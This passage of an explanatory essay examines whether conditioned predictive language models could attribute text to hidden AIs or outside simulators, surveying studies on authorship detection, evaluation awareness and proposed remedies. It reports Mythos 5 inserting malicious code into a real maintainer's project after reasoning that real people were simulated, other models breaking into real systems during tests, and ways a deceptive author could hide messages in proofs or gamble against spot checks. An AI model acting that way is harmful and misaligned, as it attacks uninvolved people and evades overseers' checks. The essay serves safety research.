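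Jermyn replied to Lucassen that a predictor gets its expectations from text, not from a preference for short descriptions. That is right for ordinary questions. But if two hypotheses fit all of that text equally well, only the prior can make one more probable than the other, and the arguments about simulators concern hypotheses of this kind.

Christiano thinks a version of his argument also applies to neural networks. The universal prior and the prior over neural networks are both very broad, and both are poor guides compared with what an intelligent reasoner would come up with. Such a reasoner can rule out most hypotheses before seeing any data, for instance by considering only worlds in which it could exist. It may therefore be easier for training to produce a good reasoner inside the network than to store good beliefs directly. The reasoner would have some goal, and many different goals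 would lead it to predict well while people could check its predictions, but it might do something else once they couldn't. Christiano considers this a serious obstacle in theory but is unsure how much it matters in practice.

In this version, training produces the untrustworthy agent inside the network itself. The agent doesn't have to find an output channel or choose among a quadrillion targets, so the disputes over a few tens of bits no longer apply. But a network controlled by such an agent is no longer a predictor, because it has an aim beyond accuracy, and no choice of condition would make its answers safe.

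A similar doubt applies to the chatbots people use today. After pretraining, developers train them further, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this training may condition the predictor, so that it predicts a particular kind of helpful writer, or it may turn the machinery the network used for predicting agents into an agent. They considered the first plausible but uncertain. The self-recognition that Asvin G. and Lindsey found suggests that further training does more than select a writer, and they describe the change as a shift toward a system that treats its outputs as its own actions. The arguments about pure predictors therefore fit base models best, but most of the evidence concerns assistants.

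### Guessing who wrote a text

Pretraining does reward a predictor for working out whether a person or an AI system wrote a passage. The two write differently, so knowing which one wrote it helps the predictor guess the next word.

The GPT-3.5 essay credited to "an AI writer" was an early sign of this. Hubinger and colleagues had put the words "This article was written by" at the end of the essay for the model to complete, and always took its most likely next word. When they put the same words at the top of the article instead, it answered "Sophia". The guesses may differ because at the end the model had already read its own essay and found it typical of AI writing. They may also differ because only AI-written articles tend to end with such a line. The model's further training could have made it more inclined to mention AI, and when they repeated the test some time later, the same prompt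 gave different text. (Sophia is also the name of a well-known humanoid robot, so even the other answer isn't clearly a person.)

By 2026 the evidence was much better. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on documents from 24 public datasets. Each model was given one document at a time, with no tools or examples, and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. On 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the entirely AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. The models may have seen some of the public datasets in training, but their accuracy on stories that appeared after their training ended was at most 3.4 percentage points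 lower than on older fiction.

These models can infer much more than the type of author. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, though neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. This shows that back inference, here from a review's text to the person who wrote it, can work well on real text.

Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could detect AI ideas in human prose, which a hidden AI might use to get its theories past an authorship filter. People had written stories in their own words from a model's ideas. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to an AI in 98% of these stories, GPT-6.1 Sol in 72% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. An AI's influence can therefore be detectable even when a person does the writing. But the models that supplied these ideas weren't trying to hide their influence,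 and a story's plot may reveal more about its origin than a theorem does.

One of their results resembles a small AI-free condition. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged a text to be human, it sometimes argued that a date in the text showed it was older than language models. On texts with human ideas and AI prose, its accuracy about the prose was 80.3% overall but 35.4% where it made this argument. The dates may not have caused the mistakes, because the model may turn to dates when it has little other evidence. When Desai and colleagues replaced every year in 190 dated documents with 2026, Opus 5.5 changed no more of its verdicts than when they reran the same prompt.

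A conditioned predictor will probably also notice AI writing in the condition. Somebody who wants to describe two thousand years without AI might ask an AI to write the newspapers, and a predictor as good as these models would recognize the style. Hubinger and colleagues make a related point about a predictor that reads its own earlier output. If it is better at detecting generated text than at producing text that passes for real, it will conclude that it is reading its own output, and then almost anything it writes next counts as a correct prediction. They expect detecting to be easier, because some things are much easier to check than to make.

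### How much of the web is AI-written

The chance that an AI wrote a given web page is no longer small. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use to train language models. They estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

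Because pages aren't reliably labeled as human- or AI-written, Visokay and colleagues used AI detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors, which they estimated partly from pages older than today's language models. The correction isn't perfect. For 2019, when almost nobody was publishing AI text, their estimates of the AI-written share still ranged from 0.8% to 4.9% across different parts of the web, though an error of that size matters little next to 24%.

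These figures describe all the pages in the archive, and the share among new pages is probably higher. If a quarter of the pages in a snapshot were new since the year before and the older pages hadn't changed, 48% of the new pages would have to contain AI text for the total to rise from 16% to 24% in that year. This example shows only the direction, because the real proportion of new pages may be quite different. Visokay and colleagues cite studies of new text, including one in which Graphite found that AI's share of new English-language articles rose sharply and then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. In another, Russell and colleagues found signs of AI use in about 9% of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, mostly at small local outlets.

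A user would cite newspapers to show that a world has no AI, but some real newspapers that never mention using AI already contain text written by it. This ordinary use of AI is very different from a hidden AI with harmful aims and should hardly change a predictor's baseline for one, though it does raise the starting probability that an AI wrote a given document. If that probability is one in four and the document has a polish three times as common in AI writing as in human writing, the probability rises to one in two. In 2019, the same polish would have been little reason to suspect an AI.

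### Suspecting a test

Outside simulators may never have run a language model, but AI companies routinely place models in simulated offices, computer networks and conversations to see how the models behave. It is therefore reasonable for a model to consider whether its surroundings are real, even without a theory of distant superintelligences.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this suspicion in six open models. They first found a direction in each network's internal activity that separated prompts announcing a real user from prompts announcing an AI evaluator. Then they checked whether the same direction separated ordinary conversations from questions taken from standard tests. In every model it did, at least moderately: given one prompt of each kind, it ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time at the best layer of the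 network, against 50% for guessing. They also had another model judge whether the outputs showed any awareness of being tested. For the OLMo-3 models, they could repeat this at four stages of training:

| Stage of training | Outputs showing any awareness, smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Imitating example answers | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Learning from preferences | 2.5% | 3.8% |
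| Training to reason | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The internal separation was already present in the base models, and it grew clearer with further training. It may not amount to a belief about being tested, because test questions differ from casual conversation in style and subject, and a good predictor has to track such differences anyway. Within a given model, the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which outputs mentioned a test. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal activity toward the "evaluator" side, the models generally mentioned tests more often, so the direction has some effect on what they write.

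Base models sometimes write that their world isn't real. The most popular post on a Reddit forum for text generated by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was "We are likely created by a computer program". GPT-2 was far too weak to have concluded this about its own data. People have written a lot of fiction and philosophy on the subject, and a predictor of human text will reproduce some of it. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) shows why it is hard to infer beliefs from such statements. The model it examined gave three incompatible descriptions of itself depending on how the question was framed, and denied being conscious in 23 of 25 direct answers, mostly in stock phrases.

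In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), the robot's camera images didn't look like photographs, yet the models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated. Where their reasoning on hazardous tasks was visible, it suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of single-exchange episodes and 6% of episodes where the model went on controlling the robot. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

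Rates are higher in tests of hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave eight models 100 invented hacking challenges in which another AI made up the results of every command. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly described these results as fabricated in 89% of runs. The figure was 24% for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for every other model. Apart from GPT-6 Astra, the models more often described the internet services they reached as real than as simulated.

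### When the simulation was real

The investigation followed an incident in July 2026. During one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test. It called the people it was attacking "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed the situation safely and asked the model whether the maintainer was real. Its answers often relied on evidence that proved nothing. For instance, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all the ones they found were for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The model also reached that conclusion more often the further it got into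 the task.

They think the most likely explanation is motivated reasoning, in which the model favors whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. If so, we can learn little from its statements about the probability a pure predictor would assign to a simulation, because a predictor has no task to finish. The statements do show that current models can think "this is only a simulation", and that this thought can change what they do when it is false.

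Anthropic found similar cases when it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. It identified three in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems while looking for a piece of hidden information in a made-up scenario. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic also found that the models' reasoning was biased toward treating real targets as simulated.

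The prompt in these cases worked somewhat like a condition, since it described a situation that wasn't the actual one. An ideal predictor would look for the best explanation of both the description and the other evidence, but these models gave the description too much weight. A model with the same habit might take a stated ban on AI at face value and miss the possibility that somebody had staged it. Today's models would then be less prone to inferring a hidden AI than the theory suggests. This is a guess from a handful of cases involving agents under pressure to complete a task, and a model that reasoned better would presumably lose the habit.

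The three break-ins also show that an absence of reports proves little. Anthropic had the records of its own tests and still had to search them afterward to learn what its models had done, and the public could not have known about it.

### What would count as evidence

These experiments show that models can identify AI authors from their writing, sometimes suspect a test, and sometimes call real people simulated. None of them shows a model predicting a hidden superintelligence. The theory makes the more specific claim that a sufficiently improbable condition will lead a predictor to attribute the text to a concealed AI and write what that AI would have written.

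Researchers could test the first half of this claim by training a network on records from an invented world, where they know the right answer. A program would generate many short histories and their official records. In one history out of a hundred, a hidden forger controls the records and always inserts a certain unusual event, which honest records report only one time in a thousand. In some histories, a later document reveals whether there was a forger. After training, the researchers would show the network a record containing the unusual event and measure the probability it gives to the later document revealing a forger. By the formula for a hidden AI, this should be about 91%. A network that continued the record without inferring who controlled it would stay near 1%.

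A harder version would leave out every example of forgery and include only essays describing how a forger would behave. This is closer to the real situation, because no training text contains a confirmed record of a superintelligence staging centuries of history. If the network still predicted forgers after improbable events, it would have inferred forgery from descriptions alone, as the argument requires.

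Researchers could give a large base model conditions about the real world, ranging from likely to very unlikely, and have it write a later inquiry into how each came about. For comparison, they would need equally unlikely conditions that no AI would have a reason to stage. They would also have to count fiction separately, since novels often feature secret machines. The theory would have some support if hidden AIs appeared more often as the conditions grew less likely, and more often than under the matched conditions. The content of a predicted textbook would be better evidence than any inquiry. If its mistakes recurred across many independent samples and weakened the same safeguard, they would look more like the work of a predicted author with a purpose than the scattered mistakes expected from a weak predictor.

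A different experiment could distinguish a general inductor from a predictor with a physical camera. Researchers would add to the training text many reports of a company that runs a million copies of this model and always shows them news of a flood on the first of June. Then they would ask the model to continue an ordinary weather report for that date. A predictor with a physical camera would predict the usual early-summer weather, however well it had learned the reports, because the company's copies don't affect the real forecast. A general inductor that treated the reports as true would predict a flood.

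## What could protect a prediction when conditions cannot?

If the flood experiment showed that a model was a general inductor, its developers couldn't fix this with a better prompt, because simulators could reproduce any prompt. The developers would have to change the model or the way people use its answers. Most such changes help only against outside simulators, though a few also help against a hidden AI.

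### Giving the predictor the right camera

According to Hubinger and colleagues, a physical camera protects a predictor from outside simulators only if the predictor has a correct idea of that camera. A predictor that is very unsure how it gets its data may consider simulated cameras possible. Simple data collection makes the real process easier to learn, but developers may not want to stop filtering their data.

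Developers could instead train a second model to act as the camera. The main predictor would output information about the world, and the second model would turn it into the text that would appear on the websites. The main predictor would still have a camera of sorts, since it would have to predict the second model's input, but that camera might be much simpler. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest training the second model with a strong preference for speed, which might make it hard for that model to become a general inductor. Getting the second model to learn the right thing is difficult because it would ideally learn from descriptions of the world paired with the resulting text, and developers mostly have only the text.

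Testing the outputs wouldn't show whether any of this had worked. If a general inductor predicts interference on one prompt in a billion, a test with a million prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including one. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues therefore hoped that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, could help ensure that a predictor has a physical camera. They thought training had a reasonable chance of producing the right kind of predictor by default, so inspecting the model might be enough.

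Interpretability research in 2026 falls well short of this. Heidari and colleagues could look for an internal signal that a model suspects a test because they had prompts that announced an evaluator, but nobody has a sample of text that came from an outside simulator. Researchers could write prompts about simulations, but the signal they found might respond to any text about simulations, such as an essay on Bostrom. Bengio and colleagues cite another 2026 study, in which language models recognized noise applied to their internal activity, as a sign that models may be able to detect training. Neither result shows what a model believes about the source of its data.

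Researchers could first test their tools on networks whose cameras they chose. Using the flood reports, they could train one network to predict the flood and another to predict the usual weather, then check whether a tool can tell the two apart from their activity on unrelated text. If a tool fails this test, researchers would have little reason to trust its results on a network whose camera nobody chose.

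A physical camera doesn't help against a hidden AI, but more powerful tools might. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly excited about directly editing a predictor's understanding of the world, so that a user could condition on the fact that there are no other AIs. They expected this to require tools about as powerful as a solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

### Assuming that the world is real

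Developers could also change the definition of a correct prediction. Under one definition, an ideal predictor reports how often each continuation follows the data across all the places where those data occur, including simulations. Under another, it takes as a fact that Earth isn't a simulation and reports how likely each continuation is on Earth.

Ruling out simulations sets q to zero in the formula for simulations, and no condition can raise a probability of zero. In the earlier example, hidden AIs and simulators would both be sure to produce a one-in-a-thousand condition. With training text up to 2026, ruling out simulations raises the chance of a genuine AI-free history from 40% to only 50%, and the other 50% is the chance of a hidden AI. With text that ends in 2010, it raises the chance from 66% to 99%. The early cutoff makes a hidden AI less likely and the assumption rules out simulations,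 so they work much better together.

Some researchers object that an AI with this assumption is defective, because it might be in a simulation and could not tell. It is generally unwise to build in an assumption that may be false. The harm depends on who else is in the simulation. If simulators copy only the predictor, the copies give wrong answers, but no users depend on them. If they simulate a whole world, including its people, and never interfere, the assumption is false but harmless, because the data continue as they would in a real world. If they do interfere, the predictor won't foresee it. Defenders of the assumption reply that such simulators control everything that happens, so they could get their way whatever the predictor wrote.

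That reply is less convincing for simulators who offer rewards, as in Matolcsi's proposal, because people who relied entirely on the predictor might never consider the offer. But people can think about simulations for themselves, and a user who wants a textbook doesn't need the predictor's opinion about them. The assumption also doesn't prevent the predictor from describing other people's doubts. If it continues an essay by someone who puts the chance of living in a simulation at 20%, the essay should still give 20%.

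However, the definition doesn't help developers build such a predictor, because training barely distinguishes it from a general inductor. Developers wouldn't know which of the two they had trained.

### Refusing to be influenced

A predictor could also ignore simulations on principle, even if it considers them likely. Simulators who run copies of a predictor to change its answer gain nothing if the answer stays the same. Similarly, blackmailing a person who never pays blackmailers is pointless.

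If simulators can foresee whether a predictor will take simulations into account, either policy can be accurate. Suppose it does, and simulators respond by running nine copies for every original. The predictor is then right to think it is probably a copy. If it ignores simulations, nobody runs copies to influence it, so ignoring them is accurate too. Users are much better off in the second case, but a predictor that aims only for accuracy has no reason to prefer it. Hubinger and colleagues object on similar grounds that refusing simulators on principle seems to require something more like an agent, which people use predictors to avoid. Such an agent might also deceive its users to serve its own goals.

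This objection is strong if the predictor has to adopt the policy itself. But its developers are agents, and they could choose for it by building a predictor that ignores simulations even if it has no reason of its own to do so. Such a predictor would behave just like one with a physical camera, so developers would again have to find a way to train it.

Simulators might still run copies of predictors that ignore simulations, because they can't be sure which ones do. If influencing one predictor is worth a million times the resources needed to simulate it, simulators gain overall as long as more than one in a million of their targets responds. A predictor that ignores simulations is still safe, because the copies don't change its answer.

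A similar refusal might make some hidden AIs less likely to fake a condition. An AI might stage centuries of research to reach readers in other worlds, and it would lose that reason if predictors never passed such texts on. But the predictor would have to recognize the staged texts and leave them out even when it considered them the most likely continuation, so it would no longer be a pure predictor. The refusal also wouldn't affect AIs that hide for other reasons.

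### A predictor that looks for itself in the world

In the 2022 interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan asked Kosoy about a mathematical theory that might remove the simulators' advantage. Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had developed it with Alexander Appel.

Infra-Bayesianism is meant for situations where none of an agent's hypotheses is true. The agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, and judges each action by its worst expected result across the set. Suppose the even-numbered bits in a string follow a pattern, and the odd-numbered bits follow a rule the agent has never considered. An ordinary Bayesian agent has to assign probabilities to the odd bits, and if those are wrong, it may fail to learn even the pattern in the even bits. An infra-Bayesian agent can make no assumptions about the odd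 bits and still learn the pattern.

Physicalism concerns the agent's point of view. In most formal models of prediction, hypotheses describe what the agent will observe. The laws of physics describe particles and fields, so a hypothesis needs very complicated "bridge rules" to translate these into, for example, the pixels of a camera. Kosoy gives the example of somebody throwing a towel over the camera, which turns all the pixels black. A physicist would immediately dismiss the idea that the laws of physics change whenever this happens, but an agent that describes the world in terms of its pixels might take it seriously, because all the pixels being black is a very simple event from its point of view.

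In the malign universal prior argument, these rules account for the bits that the direct hypothesis uses to find and read the camera. Kosoy suggests that simulators might need much simpler rules that save 100 bits, which would multiply the relative weight of their hypothesis by 2^100.

A physicalist agent uses hypotheses that describe the world from the outside. It knows its own program and searches each hypothetical world for places where that program runs. It should expect to see the inputs the program receives there. If the program doesn't run anywhere in a world, the agent can more or less ignore that world. The direct hypothesis therefore no longer needs a complicated rule to pick out one particular camera from the physics, and the simulators lose the simplicity advantage they had from avoiding that rule.

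Kosoy hopes to prove this with a version of Aumann's agreement theorem, the theorem that, roughly, people who start with the same prior and know each other's conclusions can't disagree. The theorem seems to be violated when an AI believes it is in a simulation and its users, who have the same evidence, don't. Kosoy explains this by arguing that each of them reasons from a prior tied to its own point of view, so they don't share a prior. Physicalist agents in the same universe would share one, so Kosoy conjectures that they would agree. This was still unproved in 2022, and it was also unknown how much computation the theory would require in general.

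Even if the conjecture is true, copies could remain a problem. A simulated copy runs the same program as the original, so in a world with nine simulated copies, the search would find the program in ten places. Physicalism removes the advantage that simulators get from short descriptions, as in Christiano's argument, but it is less clear that it helps against Matolcsi's simulators, who rely on running many copies. Physicalism also offers no protection against a hidden AI, which would be part of the world the hypothesis describes.

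### Withholding an answer when hypotheses disagree

These remedies are all meant to keep the predictor from favoring the wrong hypothesis. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a system that can give a wrong hypothesis a lot of weight and still behave well, because it acts only to the extent that its most plausible hypotheses agree.

The system imitates a person and can ask that person to take over at any step. It has many models of how the person behaves and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it ranks the models by weight and lists those whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and all the models above it, where α is a number set in advance. The system takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any listed model gives it, and asks the person the rest of the time. Suppose one model gives action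 A 70% and action B 30%, while another gives A 40% and B 60%. The system does A with a probability of 40% and B with a probability of 30%, and asks the person the remaining 30% of the time.

A system like this would be hard for simulators to control. In the earlier comparison of program lengths, the agents' hypothesis had about 99.9% of the weight and the direct hypothesis had 0.1%. If α is 0.0001, the direct hypothesis still makes the list. It gives the agents' message almost no probability, so the system does too, and asks the person instead. The same thing happens when one plausible hypothesis involves a hidden AI and another doesn't. This is the first of the remedies to work the same way against hidden AIs and outside simulators.

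Cohen and colleagues prove that if w is the initial weight of the correct model of the person, the chance that this model always stays on the list is at least 1 − α/w. Setting α to a hundredth of w makes that chance at least 99%. They also prove that, as long as the correct model stays on the list, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. This assumes that the world responds in the same way to an action whoever chose it. The upper limit on the event's probability under the imitator falls slowly as the event becomes less likely under the person, so the theorem is reassuring only about events that would be very unlikely under the person. Finally, they prove that the system's chance of asking for help approaches zero over time.

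One test of the method used an invented travel agency, where the imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients from a person who knew their tastes. There were 531,441 possible models of the person. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. The clients wanted a recommendation in only three eighths of the steps, so the person made about 4% of the recommendations.

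The theorem promises much less than this. It limits the expected sum of the cubes of the system's chances of asking to

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

In the travel agency, with 17 possible actions, α set to 10⁻¹⁴ and equal starting weights for all the models, the theorem's limit on questions is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The system could therefore ask a question at every step of any run anyone could carry out without exceeding it. Since α has to be smaller than w, the limit grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. If each extra bit in the description of the correct model halves w, each bit also makes the limit about 16 times larger.

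Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the system watch the person for a while before it acts, which usually raises the weight of the correct model. This doesn't help if nearly all the models behave alike during that time, as simulators would if they were waiting for one important question. The guarantees also require the correct model to be among those the system considers, which the researchers acknowledge is often unrealistic. They also have no general advice on how to choose α.

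The guarantees don't cover the textbook from the year 4000. If the plausible hypotheses overlap by 99.9% on each word, the system would need outside help about 100 times to write a book of 100,000 words, and the only people who could give it live in a world that never existed. The system could instead imitate a living researcher, who could answer its questions. But Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect pure imitation to go beyond the abilities of the people it imitates, so the user would lose most of the benefit of two thousand years of research.

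### Could an honest predictor still favor a hidden AI?

Bengio and colleagues would use what they call consequence-invariant training for their 2026 predictor, part of their "Scientist AI" design. Developers must not reward, rank or select versions of the predictor because of what happens, or what they expect to happen, when people use its answers, but they can still train it to predict those consequences.

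Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version of the requirement. For any swap of future outcomes that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its swapped version alike. In one of their examples, a point moves one step left or right each turn, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. Any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right comes true. A predictor could therefore steer the point toward +5 by forecasting 75% whenever the point is to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it is to the right, and every forecast would be accurate. But left and right are equally likely beforehand, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to pull the point toward −5 as strongly as toward +5, and can't steer it to either. It could still steer the point toward 0, because swapping left and right doesn't move 0.

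This addresses the worry that the predictor might develop aims of its own, but it doesn't stop the predictor from expecting a hidden AI. The design trains the predictor toward the posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from the prior and the data. An accurate posterior may give a high probability that a hidden AI wrote the textbook. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents, but offer two reasons not to worry. Users could discover the agent by asking the predictor how it explains the data. The system would also become more cautious, because its guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

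Suppose the chance of some disaster is 1% if nobody sees the textbook, and releasing a textbook written by a hidden AI would add 20 percentage points. If the baseline chance of a hidden AI is 0.001, a one-in-ten condition raises it to about 1%. Releasing the textbook then raises the chance of disaster to 1.2% and the odds by about a fifth. Under a one-in-a-thousand condition, the chance of a hidden AI is 50%, so releasing the textbook raises the chance of disaster to 11% and makes the odds about twelve times as high. A guardrail that withholds any answer that more than doubles the odds would release the first textbook and withhold the second.

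This addresses the problem of the hidden AI well, because the more the predictor suspects one, the less likely its text is to reach the user. The earlier drawback remains, since users still don't get answers about very unlikely conditions. The predictor must also state its suspicion when asked about harm, which brings back the problem of latent knowledge.

The guardrail is much weaker against outside simulators, because its estimate of harm comes from the predictor it checks. Matolcsi's oracle predicted that the president would approve of surrender because it predicted that simulators would show the president approving. A predictor under the same influence could predict that a harmful textbook would have good results, and the guardrail would not block it.

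Whether simulators could gain this influence depends on the prior. Bengio and colleagues consider causal models written as programs of any length and suggest giving shorter ones more weight, so their prior resembles the universal prior. They expect mechanisms that could bring about a difficult, harmful plan to make up a small share of the prior, because most mechanisms don't encode the necessary coordination. But in Christiano's argument, a short program doesn't have to encode a plan, because agents evolve while it runs and do the planning themselves. The design also requires future events to follow the same mechanisms as past ones. This rules out a hypothesis in which the laws of physics change on a certain date, but it may not rule out simulators who have planned all along to wait until that date to act.

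Their main theorem doesn't answer this question either. It limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor to C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training scores, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. They argue that R is tiny when harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor has to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of 100 users of a mental health chatbot. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is less reassuring for a textbook, where one mistake might be enough to cause harm. The theorem also measures danger by the honest posterior's estimate of harm. The safety of a system using the exact posterior is a separate assumption, and simulators who influenced the posterior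 would undermine it.

### Accepting only what a machine can check

Users could also accept only answers whose correctness doesn't depend on who wrote them, such as formal proofs. A proof checker is a program that tests every step against fixed rules. If the proof passes and the checker works, the theorem follows from its assumptions, whether the proof came from a human researcher, a hidden AI or a simulator. Users would have to run the checker themselves, because a hidden AI could fake any check in the predicted world. They would also have to isolate the checker from their other computers in case the proof contains an attack.

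Someone still has to decide what to prove. If the textbook defines "safe" and then proves that a certain AI is safe, its author may have chosen a definition that a dangerous AI meets. Users can write the definition themselves, but that may be the hardest part. Bengio and colleagues say that specifying harm well enough to withstand optimization would arguably already solve alignment. They don't need a perfect definition because theirs affects only the guardrail and their analysis, but a proof that an AI is safe would depend entirely on its definition of "safe".

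A correct proof can also carry a message. If each line of a 1,000-line proof could take either of two equally valid forms, the author could hide 1,000 bits in it, enough for 125 characters of text. Users can prevent this by having the checker delete the proof and report only that the theorem holds. This limits the author's influence on each question to one bit, whether a valid proof arrives. The author could still steer research by choosing which questions to answer, with up to 100 bits of influence over 100 questions, but users would know that every result they received was correct.

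Much of an alignment textbook would consist of claims that aren't theorems, such as that a certain training method produces honest networks, or that one kind of failure matters more than another. Users can test some of these claims, but a method that works on small networks might fail on large ones, and a malicious author would look for such a method. Hubinger and colleagues are wary of relying on occasional checks to contain a deceptive model, because the model can gamble that nobody will check a particular answer, and one bad answer might be enough for a catastrophe. A deceptive author in the predicted world could make the same gamble.

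The floor on unlikely conditions matters much less for answers that a machine can check completely. A proof that passes the check is valid even if the chance of a hidden AI is 99%. But users could check answers from any capable AI in the same way, without asking about a world without AI. They would need the AI-free condition mainly for advice that no machine can check, such as which theorems are worth proving.
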